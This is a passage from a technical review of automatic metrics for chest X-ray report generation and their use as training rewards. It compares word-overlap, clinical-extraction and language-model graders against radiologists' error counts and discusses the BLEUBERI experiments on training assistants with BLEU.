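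BERTScore values also fall in a narrow range, and chosen and rejected reports in CheXalign differed by only 0.05 on average. Some implementations subtract a baseline and rescale the values to widen the range, and papers also use different language models and embedding layers, so values from two papers may not be comparable. Rescaling doesn't affect training, because it preserves the order of the candidates, which is all DPO uses, and GRPO cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation. Changing the language model, however, can change the order.

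### Extracted clinical content: CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore

The metrics in this family discard most of the wording before they compare anything. CheXbert, a trained labeller, reads a report and marks each of 14 observations as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Thirteen are conditions or devices and the last is "no finding". CheXbert F1 then compares the labels of the two reports:

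$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of observations marked present in both reports, $FP$ the number present only in the candidate, and $FN$ the number present only in the reference. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists the five conditions in the shorter version of the score: atelectasis (partial lung collapse), an enlarged heart, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), oedema and pleural effusion. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, but a training signal needs a score for each report.

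The reference in the example has one positive label, pleural effusion. CheXbert should label A "no finding", so A has no true positives and scores 0. B should score 1 if CheXbert recognises "a little fluid at the left lung base" as an effusion. A radiologist would also rank B above A, but word overlap does not, and BERTScore probably does not either.

But a candidate that reported a massive effusion on the *right* would also score 1, because the labels record neither side nor severity. Conditions outside the 14 don't affect the score. If neither report has a positive label among the five common conditions, the five-label version is undefined (zero divided by zero), and the developer has to decide what score to give a correct normal report.

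RadGraph keeps more of the content by converting a report into a graph whose nodes are clinical entities and whose edges are relations between them, such as the link between an observation and its location. Each node is labelled as anatomy or as an observation that is present, uncertain or absent. According to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, the metric counts nodes that match in both text and type, then edges that match in both endpoints and type. It averages the F1 scores for nodes and edges.

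Annotating the example by hand in this scheme gives eight entities for the reference: small, left, pleural, effusion, pneumothorax (absent), heart, size and normal. A has six entities. Five match, but "effusion" does not, because it is present in one report and absent in the other. The reference has five relations and A has three, of which two match. That gives

$$\text{RadGraph F1}(A) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2 \cdot 5}{8 + 6} + \frac{2 \cdot 2}{5 + 3}\right) \approx 0.61$$

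B also has eight entities, but only "left", "heart" and the absent pneumothorax match. None of its five relations match, because they connect different pairs of words. Its score is about 0.19.

RadGraph F1 therefore detects the contradiction about the effusion but still ranks A far above B, because it treats "fluid" and "effusion" as unrelated words and gives the effusion no more weight than the word "size". The software might draw the graphs somewhat differently, but only large differences would reverse the ranking.

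RaTEScore addresses the problem of synonyms. One model extracts medical phrases and sorts them into types, with separate types for abnormalities and diseases that the report rules out. A second model converts each phrase into an embedding and is trained to place synonyms close together. RaTEScore pairs each phrase with its most similar counterpart in the other report, reduces the similarity if the types differ, and weights the result by type. In the example, "fluid" should earn partial credit for matching "effusion", while A should lose credit for ruling out an effusion that the reference reports. B's score should therefore be closer to A's than under RadGraph F1. Whether it overtakes A's depends on the weights and the exact similarities.

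### Fitted and language-model scores: RadCliQ and GREEN

RadVLM's reward is based on RadCliQ, a weighted combination of metrics, but published descriptions differ on which metrics it contains. *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* (Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, 2023) lists two, BLEU-2 and RadGraph F1. *FineRadScore* lists those two plus BERTScore and a similarity score based on CheXbert's output. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also lists four, but with ROUGE in place of BERTScore.

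Descriptions of RadCliQ differ partly because it has more than one version. Its developers introduced it in August 2022 with the two components that Calamida and colleagues name. In May 2023, version 1.1.0 of the code from rajpurkarlab (2023) switched to RadCliQ-v1, which the four-part descriptions fit better. If a paper gives only the name "RadCliQ", readers can't be sure which formula was used.

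The August 2022 version is simple enough to write out:

$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\, z_{\text{BLEU}} - 0.526\, z_{\text{RadGraph}}$$

Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations a component score lies above or below its mean, so a report with average scores on both components has 1.642 predicted errors. The developers fitted the weights to 200 reports that radiologists had marked, and the fit explained 42 per cent of the variation in error counts. Word overlap has slightly more weight than clinical content in this formula. Since A scores higher than B on both components and both weights are negative, A must have fewer predicted errors, whatever the means and standard deviations. In RadCliQ-v1, B should score better on the CheXbert component, but A probably scores better on the other three.

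The weights also depend on the data used to fit them. All 200 reports were impressions written by radiologists, which the developers retrieved from MIMIC-CXR because they scored highly against the reference on one metric or another. A model in training writes different texts, often longer findings sections with errors of its own, and the same weights may not suit them.

GREEN counts errors directly. A language model reads the reference and the candidate, lists the findings on which they agree, and lists the errors in six categories:

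- (a) reporting a finding that the reference does not contain
- (b) missing a finding in the reference
- (c) giving the wrong location
- (d) misjudging the severity
- (e) mentioning a comparison with an earlier study that the reference does not make
- (f) omitting a comparison that describes a change since an earlier study

For each category, the grader separates clinically significant errors, which could alter a medical decision, from insignificant ones. A short program reads the counts from the grader's text, and the score is

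$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \sum_{i=(a)}^{(f)} \text{significant errors}_i}$$

or 0 if no finding matches. Insignificant errors have no effect.

An accurate grader should find two matches in A (no pneumothorax, normal heart) and one significant error, the missing effusion, for a score of 2/3, or 0.67. It should find three matches and no significant errors in B, for a score of 1. But if the grader counts the missing small effusion as insignificant, A also scores 1. If it marks "lung base" as the wrong location for pleural fluid, B drops to 0.67. Either judgement alone produces a tie, and both together reverse the preference.

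The formula also gives a serious error less weight as the number of matches grows. If the reference contained seven more statements of normal findings and A repeated them all, A would have nine matches and one error, and would score 0.90 while still missing the effusion. GREEN separates significant errors from insignificant ones but does not rank the significant ones, so missing a small effusion lowers the score as much as missing a collapsed lung.

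Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReEvalMed* that the six categories are too coarse. There is no separate category for a wrong measurement, a possibility stated as a certainty, or a report that contradicts itself.

### Rewordings and near-copies

A and B are invented, but in *LLM-RadJudge*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran five metrics on texts with a similar contrast. They used two reference reports, one normal and one abnormal, and for each they compared a faithful rewording with near-copies that contained errors. The table shows the rewording and one near-copy for each reference. The CheXbert column is a similarity score, not F1.

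| Candidate | BLEU-2 | BERTScore | CheXbert similarity | RadGraph F1 | RadCliQ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reference: faithful rewording | 0.472 | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.600 | 1.52 |
| Normal reference: near-copy with five false findings | 0.778 | 0.886 | 0.305 | 0.671 | 0.83 |
| Abnormal reference: faithful rewording | 0.114 | 0.486 | 0.792 | 0.196 | 2.89 |
| Abnormal reference: near-copy with a single opacity instead of several | 0.850 | 0.869 | 0.942 | 0.602 | 0.82 |

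The five false findings on the normal X-ray include a pneumothorax and a rib fracture, yet four of the five metrics ranked that report above the accurate one. The exception was the CheXbert score, but it gave 0.965 to a second near-copy of the normal report that falsely described free air beneath the diaphragm, a possible sign of a perforated bowel. Free air is not one of the 14 labels. Wang and colleagues chose these cases to motivate a new metric, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

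In a larger test, Li and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite real reports with one targeted change at a time, and clinicians checked all 400 resulting pairs. Half the changes were clinically significant, such as moving a rib fracture to the other side, and half were harmless. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A good metric would have low scores in every column except the last. The location and severity columns cover statements that the rewriting made inaccurate and exclude omissions and inventions.

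| Metric | Wrong location | Wrong severity | Negation error | All significant errors | All harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 88.0 | 90.0 | 83.0 | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 94.2 | 94.5 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 99.5 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| CheXbert F1 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 69.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| RadGraph F1 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| RaTEScore | 93.1 | 90.4 | 91.7 | 89.2 | 76.4 |
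| GREEN | 66.6 | 74.0 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Five of the seven metrics gave higher average scores to reports with significant errors than to reports with harmless changes, but the study's design exaggerates this problem. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors and often cut it from the harmless ones. A harmless change therefore affected a larger share of a shorter text. As a result, the last two columns don't measure how often a metric would choose the wrong one of two reports on the same X-ray.

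Comparisons within a row are more informative, although each of the first three columns uses only ten pairs. As expected from its definition, CheXbert F1 drops clearly for negation errors and hardly at all for wrong locations. BERTScore barely changes. GREEN is the only metric with a low score for wrong locations.

GREEN scores a report 100 if it has at least one matched finding and no significant errors, however short the text. Reports with harmless changes averaged 74.8, so in many of these pairs the grader must have counted a harmless difference as a significant error or failed to find any match.

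Li and colleagues also arranged rewritten versions of four reports in five groups of increasing severity, from changes of style to contradictions. Every metric's average score was higher for the group with one significant error than for the group with minor, harmless inaccuracies, where the edits changed more words. Four reports per group is a tiny sample, but the result fits other evidence that these metrics respond to how much text changed more reliably than to the clinical meaning of the change.

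### Cost and detail

The next table compares the metrics on the properties that matter most for a training signal. The entries on negation, side and severity describe what each metric, as defined, can detect, but the software may still get these wrong.

| Metric | Cost and speed | Unit of comparison | Negation | Side | Severity | Clinical importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE-L | Almost free; ordinary processor | Words and word sequences | One word among many | One word among many | One word among many | Ignored |
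| BERTScore | One pass of a small language model per text | Words in context | Weak effect | Weak effect | Weak effect | Ignored |
| CheXbert F1 | One pass of a small labeller per text | 14 labels | Yes, for those labels | No | No | Only through the choice of labels |
| RadGraph F1 | One pass of an extraction model per text | Entities and relations | Yes | By exact word | By exact word | Ignored; all entities count equally |
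| RaTEScore | An extraction model and an embedding model | Medical phrases | Yes, as a reduction | By similarity of phrases | By similarity of phrases | Partly, by type of phrase |
| RadCliQ | The cost of all its components | One number per report | Through its components | Through its components | Through its components | Only through the fitted weights |
| GREEN | A 7-billion-parameter language model; seconds per report | Findings and errors | By the grader's judgement | An error category | An error category | Significant or insignificant |

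The metrics differ greatly in speed. Ostmeier and colleagues measured about 0.015 seconds per report for ROUGE. GREEN took 3.75 seconds on one A100 data-centre processor, or 1.06 seconds per report in batches of four. GPT-4, which can do the same grading, took up to 22 seconds. RadVLM's training run required about 1.2 million scores. At these speeds, ROUGE would need around 5 hours, GREEN about 15 days on one A100 in batches of four, and GPT-4 up to ten months if it graded the reports one after another. Running copies in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

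Commercial graders are also a problem for hospitals, which normally have to remove identifying details and get approval before sending patient reports to an outside company. Ostmeier and colleagues built GREEN as an open model partly for this reason. Even a slow grader can be practical for offline tuning, where a developer scores each candidate once.

In normal use, none of these metrics provides the training method with information about which sentence was wrong. GREEN's grader writes out each error, but the formula reduces the list to one number. *FineRadScore* has a language model propose the smallest set of line-by-line corrections that would turn the candidate into the reference, with a severity rating for each. A training method could in principle use these corrections to penalise only the faulty lines. *FineRadScore* suggests using the metric to generate preference data, but recommends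 it primarily for evaluation.

### Ties and the errors of learned graders

A score with few possible values produces ties. If CheXbert finds one condition in the reference and $k$ positive labels in the candidate, the candidate can score only 0 or $2/(1+k)$, which is 1, 0.67 or 0.5 when $k$ is 1, 2 or 3. GREEN has more possible values, but not many. With up to three matched findings and up to three significant errors, the 16 combinations of counts give only nine different scores. One match with one error scores the same as three matches with three errors, and every report without a match scores 0, whether it has one significant error or six.

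Two candidates that differ only in wording should tie, and a coarse metric then keeps GRPO from magnifying small, arbitrary differences in score. A tie is a fault when the candidates differ in something the metric leaves out. For example, CheXbert F1 gives the same score to a report of a small left effusion and a report of a large right one, so training does not favour the correct one. In the offline route, when candidates tie for the highest score, the software must choose between them by an arbitrary rule, such as their order in the file.

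Every metric here except BLEU and ROUGE-L also relies on a trained model that makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* puts the F1 of RadGraph's extractor at about 0.73 to 0.82 on held-out reports, and argues that even a perfectly faithful candidate would therefore score well below 1. This is true of a faithful rewording, because the extractor may misread one version and not the other. An exact copy would still score 1, because the extractor would make the same mistakes in both texts. Extraction errors therefore favour candidates that reuse the reference's phrasing, a bias that is not apparent from the metric's definition.

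A labeller can also lose accuracy on reports from a new source. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, the developers of the report-writing system Janus-Pro-CXR found that CheXbert's performance varied on their CXR-27 dataset, and built another labeller to use alongside it.

To build GREEN's grader, Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of reports and trained smaller models to reproduce its answers, so GREEN grades reports much as GPT-4 does. Their instructions to GPT-4 were contradictory. They asked for findings that occur in only one of the reports, then added, "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports." In one published training example, the candidate report changes "faint infiltrates" (hazy patches in the lung) in the "upper middle" field to "subpleural infiltrates" in the "upper dorsal" field.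 GPT-4 counted three matches and one significant error, the change of field, for a score of 0.75, but did not mention that "faint" had been dropped.

The smaller model adds its own errors. Its GREEN score differed from GPT-4's by 0.08 on average across 10,000 test pairs. On 200 reports marked by six radiologists, its count of significant errors differed from their average by 1.54, almost the same as GPT-4's 1.51. The radiologists differed from one another by 0.83 errors on average, so the task itself accounts for part of the discrepancy.

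Such errors matter more when the candidates' scores are close. In CheXalign, chosen and rejected reports differed by 0.37 on GREEN, and an error of 0.08 will rarely reverse a pair that far apart. But the same error can easily determine the order of eight similar candidates in a GRPO group. GREEN always gives the same pair of texts the same score, so scoring them again would not reveal the mistake.

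## BLEU as a reward for general instructions

BLEU compares only word sequences, and in the pleural effusion example it gave 0.74 to the report that missed the finding and 0 to the correct one. Yet the strongest published case for training on a simple metric rests on BLEU. *BLEUBERI* (Chang et al., NeurIPS 2025) used it as the only reward for training general assistants, and the resulting models performed almost as well as others trained with a learned reward model.

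### Earlier attempts

Training on metrics like BLEU is much older than DPO or GRPO. Machine-translation researchers used minimum risk training, which adjusts a model to reduce its expected loss over the translations it might produce, and they could base that loss on BLEU. Others used reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward, but according to Chang and colleagues, its updates were noisy and it sometimes made the output worse. Image-captioning researchers used CIDEr, which also counts shared word sequences but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, and summarisation researchers used ROUGE.

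The evidence from summarisation was discouraging. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human judgements of 2,500 summaries. ROUGE was known to rank systems well when scores were averaged over many documents, but it could hardly identify which individual summaries people liked. DPO and GRPO depend on judging individual outputs. A reward learned from human ratings produced summaries that people rated higher.

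Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reached a similar result with a large set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and then trained a summariser to maximise that model's score. People preferred summaries optimised for the reward model to those optimised for ROUGE.

Learned reward models became the usual choice for general assistants. Chang and colleagues returned to BLEU because base models and training algorithms have since improved, and because a strong language model can now write a reference answer to almost any prompt.

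### Agreement with users' choices

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues tested whether the answers people prefer also get higher BLEU scores. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one. They excluded ties and very short or very long answers, which left 889 prompts. Several language models wrote reference answers, and the answer with the higher BLEU score against these references counted as BLEU's choice. Random guessing would match the users' choices half the time.

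| Rule for choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

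The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6 per cent in its introduction and 77.6 per cent in its analysis, and both remain in its third version. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison. Across 889 prompts, BLEU with five references was correct on about 22 fewer than the smaller reward model. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so that gap could be due to chance. BLEU was also correct on about 81 more prompts than the length rule, a gap that is almost certainly not due to chance.

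ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. The average of the BLEU and reward model scores, after both were put on the same scale, agreed with users more often than either score did alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

Two of the published examples show how counting word sequences can work this well. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The language headings and the correct figure, 6.1 billion, helped the better answer score 0.18, against 0.10 for the other. Another prompt asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and required the reply in JSON, a structured data format. Both answers correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON, and it scored 8.7 out of 100, against 2.7 for the other. An answer that ignores an instruction often differs from the reference in many places,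 which can lower its BLEU score even though the metric doesn't assess meaning.

On a larger sample of 18,219 conversations, with Claude's answers as references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because equivalent mathematical expressions can look very different.

### Training on the hardest prompts

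Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, a public dataset with one answer per prompt. People wrote 45 per cent of these answers and language models wrote the rest. The base model attempted every prompt, and the 5,000 prompts on which it had the lowest BLEU scores became the training set. GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt and rewarded each one by its BLEU score against the Tulu 3 answer. For comparison, a second run used the 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of BLEU, and a third used SFT on the Tulu 3 answers to the same 5,000 prompts.

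The table shows the average score across four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The Llama model initially followed instructions poorly, so it first went through SFT on all 50,000 prompts, and its starting score was measured after SFT.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
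| SFT, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved the larger Qwen model by 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 for the reward model. The smaller Qwen model gained 3.7 points with BLEU and 6.1 with the reward model. On Llama, one pass of SFT beat both BLEU and the reward model. Random rewards produced no meaningful gain on the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement comes from BLEU and not just from GRPO.

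The one-pass results exaggerate BLEU's advantage over SFT, because one pass involves far fewer updates than the GRPO run. When Chang and colleagues gave SFT the same 1,250 updates, it overtook BLEU on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. Imitating the references was therefore at least as useful as rewarding similarity to them, and it doesn't require generating eight answers per prompt. These results support BLEU as a substitute for the reward model much better than as an improvement on imitation.

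A developer could also use SFT first and then metric rewards, as in the X-ray work. For the Qwen models, however, SFT before GRPO gave worse results than GRPO alone. This may not apply to radiology, because Qwen could already follow instructions to some extent, whereas a general model has much more to learn about X-ray reports.

BLEU also worked well only on hard prompts. The larger Qwen model reached 45.3 when trained on the 1,000 hardest prompts and 40.7 when trained on 1,000 random ones. Trained on the 1,000 easiest, it scored 33.4, slightly below its starting point. One possible reason is that all eight answers to an easy prompt already resemble the reference, so GRPO magnifies small differences in wording.

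### Quality, length and number of references

Agreement with users depended more on which model wrote the references than on how many there were. With a single reference, switching from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to Claude or GPT-4o raised agreement by more than 11 points. Going from one good reference to five added about two points, and that gain may not come from the number alone, because each extra reference came from a different model and so quality and length changed as well. BLEU's brevity penalty also uses the reference closest in length to the answer, and a larger set is more likely to contain a close match.

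Length explains why a strong model can write poor references. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to judge, while Claude's were only 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between this length mismatch and agreement with users. They suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched word sequences, which obscure the differences that matter.

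They then trained the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts with each set of references in turn.

| References used for the BLEU reward | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| Five references (Tulu 3 and four models) | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The five-reference set included the Tulu 3 answers but did slightly worse than those answers alone. References from Llama, a small open model, worked almost as well as Claude's. BLEU scores based on Gemini's references had matched users' preferences 69.5 per cent of the time, but using those references in training brought almost no improvement. They averaged about 670 tokens, and training capped answers at 512, so the policy could not match their usual length.

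Agreement with users thus predicted training results poorly. Across the five models that wrote references, the correlation between the two was 0.34, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. Combining BLEU with the reward model gave higher agreement than either alone, yet training on the combination gave 43.9, below the 45.3 for BLEU. These are single runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise. But measuring how often a metric agrees with experts on existing pairs is not enough to tell a developer how well it will work as a reward.

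### Human and factual checks

Because a language model judged the benchmarks, Chang and colleagues also had two people compare answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. The two annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they had not seen any outputs before and didn't know which version had written which answer. They judged 120 pairs, 30 from each benchmark, and could call a tie. One annotator rated the BLEU-trained version's answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of cases, and the other did so in 52.5 per cent.

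Those percentages count ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator strictly preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5 per cent of cases, so if they called more than 5 per cent of pairs a tie, the reward model won more often than BLEU. Both annotators had a clear preference in only 63 of the 120 pairs, and their agreement on those was modest (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The results are compatible with equal quality, but a test this small could miss a real difference.

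The factuality test used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. Its F1 score combines precision (the share of claims that the results support) with a measure of whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Question set | Questions | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (short factual questions) | 200 | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
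| LongFact (long factual answers) | 100 | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history questions) | 100 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

BLEU also had the highest precision on all three sets. On FreshQA, its precision was 63.9 per cent, against 56.0 for the reward model. One explanation is that BLEU rewards answers for matching the names and numbers in the reference, while a reward model scores answers without a reference and may favour one that merely sounds well informed.

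However, VeriScore does not check whether an answer is right. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model gave a wrong birth date for Kane Tanaka and wrongly said she was alive in October 2023. VeriScore still counted most of the response's 19 claims as supported, because the model had added remarks about the world wars and other events of her lifetime.

### Comparisons by other groups

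*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication, though it was testing a rival method. That method rewards an answer for containing key words from the reference in the right order and for matching the reference's length and format. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with BLEU raised the average score on five benchmarks from 11.6 to 31.6, while random rewards raised it to 12.6. But BLEU scored lower than SFT on the same prompts (36.3), a newer reward model (37.3) and the rival method (39.8).

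This confirms that BLEU provides a useful signal, but not that it matches a reward model. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference, since Jiang and colleagues drew their 10,000 prompts at random and Chang and colleagues also had weaker results with random prompts. Jiang and colleagues found little benefit from extra references either. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, their own method scored 31.1 with three references per prompt and 30.7 with one.

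Chang and colleagues could compute BLEU up to 48 times faster than the reward model's score, but scoring takes up only a small part of the time in GRPO training. A full training step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with a reward model, a saving of 7 per cent. The main saving is that BLEU needs no preference data.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a larger gap. Its own Llama model, trained to reason before answering, scored about 13 points higher on average than the Llama model trained with BLEU. These scores compare two complete training recipes, so the reward may explain only part of the gap.

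Other word-overlap metrics have had mixed results as rewards. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) used language models as judges and found that ROUGE rewards improved on the baseline. Rewards for similarity of meaning beat ROUGE by 47 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of comparisons. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, METEOR and three forms of ROUGE as rewards for answering spoken questions. Training on a metric gave the best result on that metric, usually at the expense of the others. Training on BLEU gave the best average score, but every metric in that average measured similarity to a reference.

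The choice of judge can affect the results as much as the choice of reward. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already follow instructions, using ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a conventional reward model or PrefBERT, a small reference-based metric fitted to human ratings, as the reward. GPT-4 graded answers to the full test set from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors graded answers to a sample of 150 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. The table gives the share of answers that received at least a 4.

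| Reward | GPT-4 | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| Conventional reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% |

GPT-4 gave the model trained with the conventional reward model the highest grades, but people put it below the starting model. Training had lengthened its answers from an average of 194 words to 710. The benchmark results for BLEU and its rivals also depend on language-model judges, so they could have a similar bias. GPT-4 and people both rated PrefBERT well above ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which suggests that those two are weak because of how they compare texts, not because they use a reference.

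Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) support that reading in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They gave references to language models acting as judges. References from leading models made weaker judges considerably more accurate, and high-quality references written by people could also improve stronger judges.

### Conditions in a specialist field

None of these experiments tested BLEU as a reward for specialist work such as X-ray reporting, so how far the results apply there must be inferred from the conditions in which BLEU did well.

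Chang and colleagues paid only about $350 for good model-written reference answers to 50,000 prompts. An X-ray, however, usually comes with one report, and a developer can't have a stronger model write more unless that model reads X-rays reliably. A language model could reword the existing report several times, which would make BLEU more tolerant of paraphrase, but every version would omit whatever the radiologist left out. Length should be less of a problem than it was with Gemini's references, since a model trained with SFT on an archive of reports will tend to write reports of typical length.

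The pairs from Chatbot Arena were also easier to rank than the answers compared in training. Users compared answers from two different models, which can differ greatly in quality, and the test excluded ties. GRPO has to rank several answers from a single policy, many of them nearly equal. The users were also more tolerant than radiologists. A user may prefer an answer for its layout or tone without checking the facts, whereas a radiologist compares each statement with the image. BLEU disagreed with the users on about one pair in four, and in radiology such a mistake could reward a report that misses a diagnosis.

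The largest difference is how many words an error changes. A chat answer in the wrong format or language differs from the reference almost everywhere. In a 60-word report that otherwise matches the reference exactly, replacing "small" with "no" before "effusion" reverses a finding but lowers BLEU only to about 0.96. Rewording one ten-word sentence in the middle of the same report, with no change of meaning and no words in common with the original, lowers BLEU to about 0.80, a drop more than four times as large.

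## How closely metrics agree with specialists

BLEU matched chat users' choices about three times in four, but those users were not specialists. To validate a metric for medical text, researchers ask doctors to count errors or choose between texts, then check whether the metric ranks the texts in the same order. Few such studies cover chest X-ray reports, and many of the published results depend on the same 200 reports.

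### ReXVal: errors relative to a text

That set is ReXVal, which Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. They drew 50 studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set and used the radiologist's report on each as the reference. They then searched the training set for the report that scored highest against that reference on each of four metrics (BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a similarity score based on CheXbert), which gave four candidates per study.

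Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in each candidate without knowing where it came from. They used the six categories that GREEN later adopted and separated clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. The survey page showed the reference at the top and the four candidates below it in random order. An error therefore meant a departure from the reference, whether or not the reference described the X-ray correctly.

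Researchers usually compare a metric with these counts by means of Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of reports that the metric and the radiologists put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The version used also adjusts for ties. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the metric and the radiologists order 75 per cent of pairs the same way. The table shows two sets of results for the total number of errors, the first from the ReXVal team and the second from Ostmeier and colleagues, who developed GREEN.

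| Metric | Tau, 2022 analysis | Tau, GREEN paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.46 | not tested |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | not tested | 0.56 |
| RadCliQ | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| GREEN | not tested | 0.63 |

The two columns differ by as much as 0.11 for the same metric on the same reports. Different software versions may explain some of this, and the 2024 figure for RadCliQ is for its later version. The GREEN paper also gives inconsistent figures for RadGraph F1, with 0.57 in its table and 0.47 in its text.

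The 2022 analysis gave a confidence interval of 0.497 to 0.503 for BERTScore. Fifty studies cannot determine a correlation that precisely, and Ostmeier and colleagues' interval of 0.40 to 0.56 is much more believable. With intervals that wide, the 2022 column doesn't establish any order among the metrics. RadCliQ's top rank there means even less, because the developers had fitted its weights to the same error counts.

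The counts are more informative about what happens when a developer selects the highest-scoring report, as in the offline route. Reports selected by BLEU had an average of 0.81 invented findings each, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph F1. Those selected by CheXbert similarity had about twice as many wrong locations as BLEU's (0.23 against 0.11), which is expected because the CheXbert labeller doesn't record location. Selection was far more extreme here than in CheXalign because each metric chose from an archive of more than 180,000 studies instead of four samples.

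Yu and colleagues wanted candidates good enough for radiologists to pick out individual errors, and they acknowledge that the dataset may not represent reports that differ greatly from the reference. There is a sign of this problem in the 2022 analysis, which used the metrics to score five report-writing models and a baseline that picked a random report from the archive. BLEU and RadGraph F1 ranked all five models above the baseline, but CheXbert similarity and BERTScore, which had the highest tau of any single metric, did not.

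Two metrics can also agree with radiologists about equally well and still be only weakly related to each other. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* cites taus of 0.51 to 0.53 for RadGraph F1 and BERTScore, then compares them on reports that an earlier version of RadVLM wrote for about 3,000 X-rays. An increase of one standard deviation in BERTScore was associated with an increase of only about 0.03 in RadGraph F1, partly because BERTScore was applied to the impressions and RadGraph F1 to the findings.

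### GREEN: error counts and preferences

GREEN's tau of 0.63 has a confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.69, which overlaps with those of RadCliQ (0.55 to 0.66) and ROUGE-L (0.48 to 0.63). ROUGE-L only matches words in the same order, so it is surprisingly close to GREEN, a 7-billion-parameter grader. This is probably because radiologists wrote all the candidates in ReXVal. When two texts come from the same hospital and follow the same conventions, similar wording is a fairly good sign of similar content.

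The number of errors that GREEN's grader found had a correlation of 0.79 with the radiologists' error count, higher than the GREEN score's correlation. This is partly because both are error counts, while the GREEN score also depends on the number of matched findings, which the radiologists didn't count.

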